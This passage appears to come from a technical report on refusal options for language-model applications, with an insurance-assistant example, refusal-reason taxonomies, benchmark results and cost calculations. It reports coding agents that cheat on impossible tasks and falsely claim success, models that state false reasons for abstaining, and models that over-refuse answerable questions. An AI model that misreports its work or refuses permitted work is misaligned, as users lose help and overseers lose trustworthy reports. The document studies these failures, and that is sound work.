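Zhong and colleagues describe the abort option's negative effect on the original, solvable tasks as "relatively small". In Gomez's experiment, the models solved 50.6% of the problems with neither tool nor policy and 52.5% with both. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −5.4 to +9.2 points, so a loss of up to five points is still possible. All the problems in this comparison had faulty checkers, and Gomez gave agents sound problems only without the tool, so the experiment didn't measure how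 often a model with the tool would report a fault that wasn't there.

Matter tested for false reports with a project that agents could set up by following its documentation. The agents succeeded in every run, and none filed a report. But the test covered only one project, with eight runs per condition, so it could easily have missed a false-report rate of a few percent.

Even a low rate of mistaken aborts matters if most tasks are solvable. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 tasks, 20 of them impossible, and an abort option lowers cheating on the impossible ones by 45 percentage points, as it did for GPT-5. The option would prevent nine false claims of success, but if the agent also wrongly aborted 1% of the solvable tasks, about ten would go unfinished. A developer might well accept this, because someone can see and restart an aborted task, while a false success may go unnoticed until the software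 fails.

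## Which reasons should a refusal option name?

A refusal option should name a few reasons, each leading to a different next step. For the insurance assistant, eight plausible reasons reduce to four codes plus "other". Researchers have published longer lists, but designed them to classify questions or study refusals. Annotators who applied a list of 16 categories often disagreed about which one fitted.

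### What each classification sorts

The survey by Wen and colleagues lists three grounds for abstention: the query, the model's knowledge and human values. The first is very broad and includes ambiguous questions, questions nobody could answer, insufficient context and conflicting sources. A customer can clear up an ambiguous question but can't do much about conflicting sources, so a program would need a more specific reason than "problem with the query".

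RefusalBench sorts by the defect in the material. Muhamed and colleagues built it by altering answerable questions and their source passages in known ways, each with its own expected refusal code:

- **REFUSE_AMBIGUOUS:** The wording has several plausible readings, such as "bat" for an animal or a piece of sports equipment.
- **REFUSE_CONTRADICTORY:** The passage contains inconsistent facts, such as revenue of both $10 million and $12 million.
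- **REFUSE_MISSING:** The passage lacks a necessary fact, such as the name of the chief executive.
- **REFUSE_FALSE_PREMISE:** The question assumes something that the passage contradicts, such as the existence of a "Mars division".
- **REFUSE_GRANULARITY:** The passage has the wrong level of detail, such as two people's salaries when the question asks for a city's average income.
- **REFUSE_NONFACTUAL:** The question asks for an opinion or prediction that the facts can't supply, such as which painting is more beautiful when the passage gives only their dimensions.

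These codes suit an application that answers from documents, because each describes a defect visible in the question or the passage. But a defect doesn't always justify a refusal. The benchmark also contains mild versions of all six defects, which a competent model should resolve before answering the question. For instance, "bat" isn't really ambiguous in a passage about baseball.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) sorts the questions in 17 existing datasets and three adapted from popular benchmarks into six scenarios: answer unknown, false premise, stale (the answer may have changed since training), subjective, underspecified context and underspecified intent. A question has underspecified context if more context would make it answerable, underspecified intent if the gap is in the question itself, and an unknown answer if no further detail would help. Kirichenko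 and colleagues note that the scenarios overlap and don't cover everything.

Some of AbstentionBench's data comes from CoCoNot, an earlier collection of requests that a model should not simply comply with. Kirichenko and colleagues list CoCoNot's categories as false presumptions, humanizing (treating the model as a person), incomprehensible, subjective, temporal, unknowns, unsupported, underspecification and safety. "Unsupported" covers requests that the model lacks the means to fulfil, such as producing an image when it can only write text. None of AbstentionBench's six scenarios covers these requests, so Kirichenko and colleagues put them under "answer unknown", which is a poor fit.

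von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, classify refusals instead of questions. They collected them from datasets used to train models and divided them into things a model cannot do and things it should not do, with 16 categories in all. The "cannot" group includes unsupported formats, missing skills, invalid premises and four kinds of missing information: events after the training cutoff, facts nobody knows, facts absent from the training data, and context the user didn't provide. The "should not" group includes illegal requests, privacy violations and anything the developer's own instructions prohibit.

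In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort refusals by the justification the model gives: none, lack of capability, policy, or ethics. They draw on pragmatics, the study of how people use language in social situations, because a moralizing refusal may affect a user differently from an apologetic one. "My guidelines don't allow that" is a policy refusal and "that would hurt someone" is an ethical one, even if both answer the same request. The scheme is useful for studying tone, but the justification given may not be what caused the refusal.

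The table compares the six classifications. A dash means that the classification doesn't name the problem.

| Problem | Wen and colleagues | Muhamed and colleagues | Kirichenko and colleagues | CoCoNot | von Recum and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed fact is absent | Query | Missing | Underspecified context | – | Missing context | Capacity |
| Question is unclear | Query | Ambiguous | Underspecified intent | Underspecification, incomprehensible | Invalid premise, missing context | – |
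| Sources conflict | Query | Contradictory | – | – | – | – |
| Premise is false | – | False premise | False premise | False presumptions | Invalid premise | – |
| Level of detail is wrong | – | Granularity | – | – | – | – |
| Question asks for an opinion | Values | Non-factual | Subjective | Subjective, humanizing | Missing identity | Capacity |
| Nobody knows the answer | Query | Non-factual (predictions) | Answer unknown | Unknowns | Unknown information | – |
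| Model's knowledge is old or incomplete | Knowledge | – | Stale | Temporal | Knowledge cutoff, training data limits | Capacity |
| Model lacks a tool or skill | Knowledge | – | – | Unsupported | Modalities, skills | Capacity |
| Rules forbid an answer | Values | – | – | Safety | "Should not" group | Policy, ethics |

Only two of the six classifications include conflicting sources, and only RefusalBench includes the wrong level of detail. Both problems arise mainly when a model works from documents. Five include outdated knowledge, which matters less for an assistant that must answer from a customer's current policy. None has a category for questions that only an employee may decide, but von Recum and colleagues' category for developer instructions would cover them if the prompt reserved such decisions for staff.

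### How health records explain a missing value

Designers of health records have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. FHIR, HL7's standard for exchanging health data, includes *DataAbsentReason*, a list of codes for explaining why a record lacks an expected value. In Release 4, the list has 15 codes, eight of them general and seven nested under "unknown" or "error".

Suppose a hospital record has no entry for a patient's drug allergies. If the FHIR code for the missing entry is "not-asked", a nurse should ask. If it is "asked-unknown", the patient doesn't know, so the nurse should try the family doctor instead. "Asked-declined" means the patient chose not to answer, so someone may need to explain why the question matters. "Masked" means the information is unavailable for security or privacy reasons, so a doctor may need to request access. A plain null would hide these differences,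 and a carelessly written program might treat it as "no allergies".

A reason can itself reveal too much. HL7 warns that using the code "masked" may breach confidentiality, presumably because it suggests there is something to hide. HL7 keeps the code because staff sometimes need to know to seek access by another route.

Another code, "temp-unknown", means the value may become known later. DICOM's *Imaging Reports using HL7 Clinical Document Architecture* (2026), part of a standard for medical images, illustrates an older version of this code with an unconscious patient who arrives without identification. The hospital expects to learn the date of birth when the patient wakes up or a relative arrives.

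Even a carefully defined code may not determine what to do next. SNOMED International's *Flavours of Null and Degrees of Certainty* (2021), a discussion among specialists in medical terminology, gives two meanings of "not asked". In some settings, the patient has left and staff will probably never learn the answer. In end-of-life care, staff may have put off asking where a patient would prefer to die because the diagnosis was too recent, but they still need to ask. A program that treated both cases alike would either drop an important question or keep reminding staff to ask a patient who has left.

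openEHR, another standard for health records, has only four codes: no information, unknown, masked and not applicable. Its designers argue that a patient who says "I don't know" has given an answer, which belongs among the field's normal values. They reserve the null codes mainly for technical failures to obtain data. One commentator on the same page wanted to keep "not asked" but conceded that it made a difference "probably not to a system, but maybe to a user".

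### Four tests for a list of reasons

The research classifications and the health codes suggest four tests for a list of refusal reasons.

The model's input must contain the information that determines which code applies. Von Recum and colleagues found that annotators often confused "training data limits" with other kinds of missing information, such as "knowledge cutoff". To tell them apart, an annotator has to judge whether a fact could have been in the training data, which is usually secret, and a model would have to guess too. A distinction in HL7's *NullFlavor*, a discussion of an older set of codes, raises the same problem. One contributor, Julie James, separates a value that someone is still investigating from one that someone has sought and not found. This matters to an application deciding whether to search again, but if the model receives only two policy pages, they don't show how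 many searches came before, so the application has to keep track of that.

Two people should choose the same code for the same case. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of an owner who asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. One person might call this underspecified context because a fact about the dog is missing, while another might call it underspecified intent because the gap is in the question. A developer can find such ambiguities by having two colleagues separately label the same fifty unanswerable questions and then discussing every disagreement.

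Each code should lead to a different next step. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with only two codes. A model considers a question from several angles. For "Who is the bell ringer of Notre Dame?", a literary angle suggests Quasimodo and a historical one suggests real people. If the answers conflict, the system explains the conflict. If they mostly amount to "I don't know", it reports a lack of knowledge. Both are refusals, but they give the user different information.

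Finally, the list needs a rule for overlaps and an "other" option. Von Recum and colleagues tried to make their categories mutually exclusive and concluded that they couldn't, because someone can always construct a request that belongs to two of them. For example, a text-only model asked for a graphic image can't produce images and may also have a rule against the content. Von Recum and colleagues let annotators assign several categories, but an enum accepts only one value, so a developer who uses an enum has to decide which reason takes priority. Without an "other" option, a model whose reason isn't listed would have to choose a wrong one, just as a required yes/no field forces it to choose a wrong answer.

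### From eight reasons to five codes

The table shows whether each reason for refusing leads to a different next step for the insurance assistant. It covers the six reasons from RefusalBench, plus a missing detail about the customer and a request that the company's rules forbid.

| Candidate reason | Example | Next step | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | No page defines "dwelling" | Search the policy again | missing_information |
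| Wrong level of detail | The pages give a limit for all buildings together, not for the garage | Search the policy again | missing_information |
| Ambiguous question | The customer has two insured homes and doesn't say which one they mean | Ask the customer | customer_input_needed |
| Missing customer detail | The policy covers attached garages, but the customer hasn't said whether theirs is attached | Ask the customer | customer_input_needed |
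| False premise | The customer asks what their "flood extension" pays, but the pages show that they have none | Point this out and ask what they want to know | customer_input_needed |
| Conflicting pages | One page gives a limit of €5,000 and another gives €10,000 | Hand over to an employee | staff_decision_needed |
| Opinion or prediction | "Will you accept my claim?" | Hand over to an employee | staff_decision_needed |
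| Forbidden request | The customer asks how to hide earlier damage from the insurer | Decline, without searching or asking | not_permitted |

Some of these merges depend on the company. Predictions and conflicting pages share a code only because the same employees would handle both. If a separate team maintained the policy documents, conflicting pages should have their own code.

Questions with false premises are a borderline case. "You don't have a flood extension" is a supported answer, and a form with a text field could record it as one. The assistant's form allows only yes or no, so the correction has to go into a refusal. Test results can depend on whether such a correction counts as an answer or a refusal. Kirichenko and colleagues instruct their judge model to count it as an abstention, but a developer might reasonably count it as a correct answer.

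With "other" added, the list has five codes. The model should use the first one that applies:

1. **not_permitted:** The application's rules forbid an answer, whatever the pages contain.
2. **customer_input_needed:** The question has several plausible readings or rests on a mistake that the pages reveal, or the pages show that the answer depends on something the customer hasn't said.
3. **staff_decision_needed:** The pages give conflicting answers, or the question calls for a judgment or prediction.
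4. **missing_information:** The pages don't answer the question, but another part of the policy might.
5. **other:** No other code fits, and the accompanying note explains why.

This order prevents wasted work. The application shouldn't search for an answer it isn't allowed to give. It needs to know which home the customer means before it can search the right policy or pass a complete question to an employee. "Missing_information" comes after "staff_decision_needed" because the application can't find out from any page whether an employee will accept a claim.

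The definitions also have to separate codes that would otherwise overlap. Someone could describe any two conflicting pages as missing information, since neither page specifies which one is in force. Under these definitions, "missing_information" applies only if the pages contain no answer, so it doesn't cover conflicting pages, which contain two.

In the original flood question, the pages cover "the dwelling" but don't define it. Whether the garage is attached might matter, but nothing in the pages shows that it does, so the code is "missing_information". Suppose the application searches again and finds that "dwelling" includes attached garages only. The pages now show that the answer depends on a detail the customer hasn't given, so the code changes to "customer_input_needed", and the assistant asks in the note whether the garage is attached. If the customer replies that it is at the end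 of the garden, the assistant can answer "no" and cite the definition.

If the second search finds nothing, the model will probably return "missing_information" again, because its input hasn't changed. The application can keep track of the searches it has run and hand the question to an employee. This is also a reason to have the model report what is wrong instead of choosing the next step with a code such as "search_again". The model can detect the defect in the pages, but its input may not show whether a search has already failed or whether anyone is in the office.

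"Not_permitted" can itself reveal private information. If someone asks about a neighbor's policy, a reply that the assistant may not discuss it could confirm that the neighbor is a customer. HL7 describes the same problem with "masked". The code should therefore go to the program, while the person gets a neutral reply. The application should also check who is allowed to see a policy before it gives the model any pages, because the model can't verify who is asking.

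### Few codes or many?

The best evidence against long lists comes from von Recum and colleagues, who had four annotators independently classify 501 refusals. All four chose the same single category for only 27% of the refusals, and for about 10% they used four or more different categories. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.42 to 0.59 between pairs of annotators.

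These figures probably understate how well people would agree on ordinary refusals. Von Recum and colleagues chose a varied sample with many unusual cases, and some refusals gave no clear reason, so the annotators had to infer one. At least three of the four annotators still agreed on a category for more than 70% of the sample. Von Recum and colleagues suggest merging the four kinds of missing information for some uses.

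Li and colleagues used only four rationales, and two team members who independently coded 100 responses to harmful requests agreed on the rationale for all 77 refusals. This doesn't show that four categories work better than 16. The coders belonged to the team that wrote the definitions and refined them over three pilot rounds. They also only had to identify the reason each refusal stated, whereas von Recum and colleagues' annotators sometimes had to infer an unstated one.

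Neither study measures whether people agree on the right code after reading the question and the documents, which is what a developer needs to know. Muhamed and colleagues come closer, since an expert checked 180 altered items from each of their two benchmarks and approved 93.1% and 88.3% of them. But one person's approval can't show whether two people would independently choose the same code. Some codes may also be harder to identify than others. When models generated test items and other models checked them, items for contradictions and opinions passed more than 95% of the time on the single-passage benchmark. Items for ambiguity and missing information passed only 75–85% of the time, even when the best models wrote them. Ambiguity and missing information are two of the most important problems for the insurance assistant.

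Merging codes removes disagreements that don't affect what the application does. Suppose two employees label 100 refusals with the eight original reasons and agree on 70. In 18 of the other 30, one chose "missing fact" and the other chose "wrong level of detail". Both reasons lead to another search, so they can be merged, which raises agreement to 88. Some of that gain is automatic, because people agree by chance more often when they have fewer options.

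More codes can help developers find out what is going wrong. If the assistant returns the merged code "missing_information" 300 times in a month, its developer can't tell from the code whether the search keeps missing definitions or the policies lack limits for individual buildings, and these problems need different fixes. But a longer list would help only if the model chose its codes reliably, and Muhamed and colleagues found that models often recognize that they should refuse but give the wrong reason.

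A free-text note can preserve the detail without a longer list. In HL7's discussion of its older codes, Dipak Kalra argues that a code for "clinical judgment" is of little use to the next doctor without an explanation of its basis. He also expects any standard list of clinical reasons to need frequent revision. Similarly, for the insurance assistant, "The pages give a limit for all buildings but not for the garage" is more useful to an employee than "wrong level of detail". A developer can sort a month's notes into finer categories later, when no customer is waiting.

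Nested codes are another compromise. HL7 originally gave "not-asked" and "unknown" equal rank but later put "not-asked" under "unknown". According to HL7's *SDOH Clinical Care*, a guide to recording patients' social circumstances, a nested code implies the one above it. A program that doesn't need the distinction can therefore treat "not-asked" as "unknown". Applications can also use only part of a shared list. *SDOH Clinical Care* uses six of the codes, and sundhed.dk's *ValueSet ehealth data absent reason* (2023), from a Danish health service, uses only "asked-declined" and "error".

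For a new application, it is probably best to start with the short list and read the notes that come with "other". If the same reason keeps appearing in those notes and needs its own handling, the developer can add a code for it. Adding a code later is easier than removing one that other programs may already depend on.

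## Can models name the right reason, and does naming reasons reduce fabrication?

Models often refuse correctly but name the wrong reason. In RefusalBench, GPT-4o refused about 96 of every 100 unanswerable single-passage questions but gave the right reason code for only about 52. Whether naming reasons reduces fabricated answers is still an open question. Answering it would require testing models on the same questions with no refusal option, with a plain refusal option, and with a list of refusal reasons. A brief search found no such test. In the closest comparison, which used questions about images, naming the reason increased refusals in two models and decreased them in a third.

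### How RefusalBench tests reasons

For the single-passage test, Muhamed and colleagues altered 100 answerable questions, each paired with a Wikipedia passage containing the answer. All the leading models in the study had answered the original questions correctly, so a failure after the change would come from the defect it introduced rather than the question's difficulty.

The team compiled 176 ways to alter a question or its passage, about ten for each combination of six defects and three intensities. The model should refuse only at the medium and high intensities. In the insurance example, a low-intensity contradiction might be two pages that give different limits, with one labeled out of date. Without that label, the model should refuse.

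Four models (Claude-4-Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Amazon's Nova-Pro) applied these methods, and an altered item entered the benchmark only if all four approved it. This produced 1,600 single-passage items. Another 1,506 items came from 100 questions about science, health, business, law and finance. Each of these came with ten passages, at most five of them relevant.

Muhamed and colleagues then tested more than 30 models and variants. They prompted each model to answer from the passages alone or return one of the six codes or "REFUSE_OTHER". The prompt defined every code, gave an example and set an order of priority for cases that fitted several codes, with "missing information" last. Nothing enforced the format, and on the single-passage test a judge model accepted a code even if other text surrounded it.

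### When a correct refusal counts as a failure

The benchmark's main measure, refusal accuracy, is the share of unanswerable questions that a model refuses with the right code. Claude-4-Sonnet scored highest with a single passage, at 73.0%, but its score fell to 36.1% with ten passages. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest ten-passage score, 47.4%.

A refusal with the wrong code lowers this score as much as an invented answer does, so counting invented answers requires separating the two. On the single-passage test, GPT-4o failed to refuse 4.3% of the unanswerable questions and refused the other 95.7%. It chose the right code for 54.1% of those refusals, so it refused with the right code on about 52% of the questions (0.957 × 0.541). The table gives the same breakdown for both tests, per 100 unanswerable questions. Its figures are approximate because several combine rates that Muhamed and colleagues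 report separately.

| Model and test | Answered | Refused, wrong code | Refused, right code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one passage | 4 | 44 | 52 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet, one passage | 11 | 16 | 73 |
| GPT-4o, ten passages | 6 | 54 | 40 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet, ten passages | 47 | 17 | 36 |

On the single-passage test, Claude-4-Sonnet had much higher refusal accuracy than GPT-4o, yet it answered more than twice as many unanswerable questions. With ten passages, the two models had similar scores, but GPT-4o mostly refused but chose the wrong code, while Claude-4-Sonnet answered nearly half the questions it should have refused.

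This doesn't make GPT-4o the better choice. It also refused 62.8% of the answerable single-passage questions, and with ten passages it attempted only 49 of roughly 450. (The conflicting figure of 88.4% mentioned earlier appears to be GPT-4o's refusal rate over all questions, answerable or not.)

### "Missing information" as a default

Many of the wrong codes were "missing information". Across models, this code made up 25% of predictions on the single-passage test, though only about a sixth of the items had that defect. GPT-4o chose the right code for 98.2% of the items with missing information but for less than 52% of the items of each other type. A model that always returned "missing information" would score 100% on items with that defect, so a high score on this code is weak evidence that a model can diagnose the problem.

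The hardest defect to identify was the wrong level of detail. Claude-4-Sonnet did best, with 31.1%, but at medium intensity it labeled half of these items as missing information, even though the prompt explained the difference between the two codes.

Whether that counts as an error depends partly on how the categories are defined. If a question asks for the average salary of fifty employees and the passage gives only two salaries, the other 48 are indeed missing. The error would do no harm in the insurance assistant, where both defects share one code and lead to another search. Mistaking an ambiguous question for missing information, another common error, would be more harmful, because the assistant would search the policy again when it should have asked the customer which home they meant.

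Bad test items can't explain most of GPT-4o's errors, because GPT-4o was one of the four models that had to approve every item and its expected code. But when it checked the items, it was given the original question, the altered version and the intended defect, whereas during the test it had to find the defect itself. A developer who asks a model to review an example and its label may therefore greatly overestimate how well the model will perform in the application.

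Asking models for a confidence level would not have exposed many of the errors. In a separate run, models chose the highest level, 90–100% sure, for at least 73% of their replies. At that level, 68.5% of Claude-4-Sonnet's replies and 40.6% of GPT-4.1's were right.

### Size, reasoning and training

Larger models were not reliably better at refusing with the right code. Refusal accuracy in the OLMo-2 family rose from 5.1% at 1 billion parameters to 19.3% at 32 billion, but the Qwen 1.5 models stayed below 17% at every size up to 72 billion. Letting Claude-4-Sonnet reason for up to 4,096 tokens before replying improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point.

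Training made more difference. Muhamed and colleagues compared two sets of OLMo-2 models, one trained on example replies and one that had undergone direct preference optimization (DPO). The DPO versions had higher refusal accuracy at every size, and the largest gain was 3.4-fold, at 7 billion parameters. The researchers conclude that developers can train this skill, which is plausible. But even the best OLMo-2 model named the right reason for fewer than one in five unanswerable questions, and the comparison doesn't show what training on the codes would achieve.

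All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and a brief search found no RefusalBench results for newer ones. Current models may well do better, but the Arctic science test showed that some are still not good at recognizing when to refuse. A developer should therefore measure how accurate a model's refusal codes are before relying on them.

### Reasons in the model's own words

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, let models explain their refusals in their own words. They asked three open-weight models 900 questions about 176 images. None of the questions could be answered from the image. Some questions had a false premise or a vague description, and others asked for a subjective judgment or needed context from outside the image. A judge model sorted the replies into attempted answers, evidence-based refusals, safety refusals and generic refusals, which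 gave no clear reason.

Each question appeared without an added instruction and with each of three:

- **Safety:** Refuse harmful requests and answer benign ones normally.
- **General:** Refuse if the request "should not be answered".
- **Evidence:** Refuse if the image provides too little evidence or the answer is uncertain.

All three also asked for an explanation. The table gives the percentage of questions refused when the instruction came before the question, with evidence-based refusals in parentheses.

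| Model | No instruction | Safety | General | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 14 (9) | 27 (16) | 55 (37) | 41 (32) |
| InternVL3-8B | 27 (19) | 33 (19) | 57 (41) | 65 (55) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35 (24) | 33 (23) | 56 (44) | 65 (56) |

The general and evidence instructions both prevented many unsupported answers. Naming evidence as the reason worked better than the general instruction in the two larger models but worse in the smallest. It also raised the share of refusals that cited the evidence in all three models, for example from 71% to 84% in InternVL3-8B.

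In the two larger models, moving one of the two instructions has at least as large an effect as switching between them. When the evidence instruction came after the question, refusals fell by about eight points in both InternVL models and rose by 15 in Qwen. Across the three instructions, moving the instruction changed the type of reply for 21–32% of questions. An instruction's position can therefore affect both whether a model refuses and which reason it gives.

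Suresh and colleagues also trained the models on 10,000 examples. Training on example replies had the largest effect. Without any instruction, refusals rose from 14% to 88% in InternVL3-2B, from 27% to 90% in InternVL3-8B and from 35% to 95% in Qwen, and nearly all of the refusals cited the evidence. But after this training, 28% of InternVL3-2B's replies combined a refusal with an attempted answer. A schema with separate branches for answers and refusals would prevent most of these mixed replies, though a model could still put a guess in the free-text note.

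DPO produced refusal rates of 31% in InternVL3-8B and 89% in Qwen. None of the trained models refused to describe any of the 176 images, so they had not learned to refuse everything. But describing an image is so easy that this result reveals little about false refusals on harder questions.

### Does the stated reason reflect the cause?

A model can give an accurate reason for refusing that isn't what caused the refusal. Every image in the visual study lacked the evidence needed to answer, so refusals that cited insufficient evidence were always accurate. With the safety instruction added, InternVL3-2B switched from answering to refusing on 17.8% of the questions. These new refusals cited insufficient evidence on 9.7% of all questions and safety on only 1.1%. The images and questions hadn't changed, so the instruction, which was about harm, probably caused even the refusals that cited insufficient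 evidence.

In another experiment, Suresh and colleagues kept the prompt the same and shifted the models' internal activations in a direction associated with refusing. Depending on the model and instruction, 43% to 82% of the answers that became refusals cited insufficient evidence. The shift may have made the models act on a lack of evidence they had already detected, in which case the stated reason was still part of why they refused, but the results can't establish whether this happened.

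Models can also give false reasons for not answering. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* used logic questions whose correct answer was always true or false. When three 2026 models chose "Unknown" for some of them, Ling, Liu and colleagues asked the models whether they had been unable to answer or the questions were objectively unanswerable. The models wrongly chose "objectively unanswerable" in 94.6–100% of cases.

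The paper's figures only partly support its claim that the models were denying an ability they have. Without the "Unknown" option, the models got about 66% of these questions right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If they guessed whenever they couldn't work out the answer, they could solve only about a third of the questions, and "unable to answer" would have been correct for the rest. The models also explained their choice afterwards, and a reason code returned with the refusal might be more accurate.

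Developers learn even less from a refusal that gives no reason. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), a study of how models choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of calls in one task when the gamble came first and 1% when the certain outcome did. The researchers found this pattern by changing the order and counting refusals, but could not investigate further because the safety filter returned a refusal code without a reason. A reason would have given them a starting point, but probably not the explanation, since no ordinary list of codes includes the order of the options.

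Research on models' internal activations suggests why the reason a model gives for refusing might differ from what caused the refusal. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, studied refusals over ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and safety in two small open-weight models. They used pairs of prompts that differed in one phrase, such as a real or an invented book title, and calculated the average difference in activations to get one direction for each kind of refusal.

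In Qwen3-4B, the three directions had cosine similarities of 0.09 to 0.19, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. This overlap is small but larger than that of random directions, whose similarities were within about 0.02 of zero. The overlap also affected behavior. When Itai and colleagues weakened the safety direction, the model stopped expressing doubt about who had played an invented film character and named an actress who doesn't exist.

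The different kinds of refusal therefore seem to share some causes but not others. A shared tendency to refuse could lead a model to refuse first and then pick a reason that fits. That would be consistent with the overuse of "missing information" in RefusalBench, but no one has shown that this happened in RefusalBench, and Itai and colleagues tested different models.

A code used to choose the next step mainly needs to describe the material accurately. If no page defines "dwelling", another search is sensible whatever caused the refusal. The cause matters more when a developer uses a month's codes to decide what to fix. If the codes indicate missing pages but the cause is an overcautious sentence in the prompt, a better search won't reduce the refusals.

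### Could a list of reasons prevent more fabrication?

The best argument for named reasons is that they indicate what to check. A model that can return "conflicting pages" has a cue to compare the pages, which "cannot_determine" doesn't provide. Specific wording helped in Matter's experiment with coding agents, where a policy had little effect until it named the forbidden shortcut. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models have an internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable but fail to express it by abstaining, so a specific code might make abstaining easier.

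However, any benefit might come from describing the defects in the prompt rather than from the codes themselves. A developer could include the same descriptions and still offer only a plain refusal.

The order of the fields also matters. Models write from left to right, so if "status" comes before "reason_code", the model decides to refuse before it names the reason. The form would need to start with a field such as "problem_found", with "none" among its values, to prompt a check before that decision.

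Codes could also do harm by leading models to refuse more often, even when the label makes no sense. When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular", models chose it for more than 30% of the questions in one set of logic problems. With "Cerulean" as the label, one model wrote, "I'll go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty." Adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option questions had little effect, though, so this problem may be worst when there are only two possible answers, as in the insurance assistant's yes/no field.

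A wrong reason code can itself be a fabrication. If the assistant reports that two pages conflict when they don't, an employee might spend time looking for the conflict. A plain refusal makes no such claim, so giving the assistant a list of reasons could lead it to invent explanations even if it invents fewer answers.

Under constrained decoding, splitting a refusal value into several reason codes can also make a model answer when it would otherwise have refused. Suppose that, after masking, a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30, "no" 0.10 and "cannot_determine" 0.60. With greedy decoding, it refuses. If four codes replace "cannot_determine" and divide its 0.60 into 0.25, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08, "yes" becomes the most probable single value and the model answers, even though refusing is still twice as likely as "yes" overall. A separate status field avoids this by keeping the whole 0.60 on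 one value, "not_answered". Codes that begin with the same token, as RefusalBench's do with "REFUSE", should have a similar effect.

### The missing experiment

The visual study doesn't show which of these arguments is right. Its evidence instruction differed from its general one both in naming a reason and in specifying when to refuse. The study also used no schema. It lacked answerable questions of similar difficulty, so it couldn't measure false refusals. RefusalBench included answerable questions, but its standard prompt always offered the full list of codes.

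A direct test would give the same questions to the same models in five formats:

| Format | Ways to refuse | Guidance in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No option | None | None |
| Plain option | "cannot_determine" | Refuse if the pages don't support an answer |
| Plain option with defects | "cannot_determine" | The same, plus a description of each defect |
| Reason after decision | Status, then a code | Same text as the row above |
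| Reason before decision | A code or "none", then the answer if there is one | Same text as the row above |

Comparing the first two rows would measure the effect of a refusal option with a basic rule. Comparing the second and third would show whether describing the defects helps. The last two rows would show whether also having the model name the defect helps, and whether it helps to do so before deciding. Without the third row, a good result for named reasons could come entirely from the longer prompt.

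The questions should come in pairs, one answerable from its pages and one not, with realistic near misses such as the clause about "the dwelling". Two people should label each defect independently before any model runs. The main outcome would be the missed-refusal rate. The test should also report false refusals, broken outputs and false reasons, including those given for answerable questions. It should run each format with and without constrained decoding, and with the guidance both before and after the question.

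Testing both formats on the same set of about 500 unanswerable questions would be enough to detect a moderate effect in a single model. Suppose the missed-refusal rate is 25% with one format and 20% with the other. If 20% of the questions change outcome between formats, the 95% margin of error on that difference would be about ±3.9 points. With different questions for each format, it would be about ±5.2 points, so the difference could be chance. The 20% figure is realistic, since moving an instruction changed whether models refused on 14–24% of questions in the visual study.

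The same materials could test whether the defect a model names caused its refusal. If a model refuses and cites a missing definition, the researchers would add the definition and ask again. In a comparison run, they would instead add an irrelevant page of the same length. If the model answers when given the definition but still refuses when given the irrelevant page, the missing definition probably caused the refusal. If it refuses both times, something else was enough to make it refuse.

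## How much helpfulness does a refusal option cost?

A refusal option makes a model less helpful when the model refuses a question it would otherwise have answered correctly. This loss can be small. In one training experiment, a model given a neutral score for refusing gave 20 percentage points fewer wrong answers and only four points fewer correct ones than a model penalized as much for refusing as for being wrong. The loss can also be large, since some models decline about half the questions on a test of general knowledge. Whether a developer should accept it depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be, what happens after a refusal, and how many questions are unanswerable.

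### The break-even rule

Suppose a right answer is worth *b* points, a wrong one costs *c* and a refusal costs *r*. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, and refusing is worth −*r*. Answering is the better choice when:

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* > −*r*

Collecting the terms with *p* gives the break-even rule:

*p* > (*c* − *r*) / (*b* + *c*)

Suppose the insurance assistant gains 1 point for a right answer and loses 4 for a wrong one, because a customer who wrongly believes their garage is covered may not buy the insurance they need. If refusing scores 0, the assistant should answer only when its chance of being right is above 80%. If refusing loses half a point, the threshold falls to 70%. At a 75% chance, answering scores 0.75 − 1 = −0.25 points on average, which is worse than a refusal that scores 0 but better than one that loses 0.5.

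C. K. Chow worked out the rule for machines that read printed characters, in papers published in 1957 and 1970. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to tests of language models. They want the penalty for errors stated openly in each test. In their version, a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and an error loses *L* points, so the threshold for answering is *L*/(1 + *L*).

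The penalty for an error can depend on which answer is wrong. If a false "yes" loses the insurer 9 points, a false "no" loses it 1, and a refusal loses it none, then the assistant should be 90% sure before it answers "yes" but only 50% sure before it answers "no".

If the company counts every unsupported answer as wrong, the assistant has almost no chance of answering the flood question correctly, so it should refuse unless the company considers a refusal nearly as bad as a wrong answer.

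### Why the cost of refusing depends on the reason

A refusal that triggers another search usually loses fewer points than one that ends the conversation, and may even gain some. Suppose the assistant returns "missing_information" and the application searches the policy again, for a loss of 0.1 points in time and computing. The search finds the missing page 60% of the time, and the assistant then gives a right answer, which earns 1 point. Otherwise, an employee takes over, which loses 1 point. On average, this refusal is worth −0.1 + 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.1 points, so *r* is −0.1 and the threshold rises to 4.1/5, or 82%.

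If the search finds nothing, refusing again means going straight to the employee, so *r* is 1 and the threshold is 60%. An assistant with a 70% chance of being right should therefore search first and, if that fails, answer anyway, provided the company accepts answers without a supporting page.

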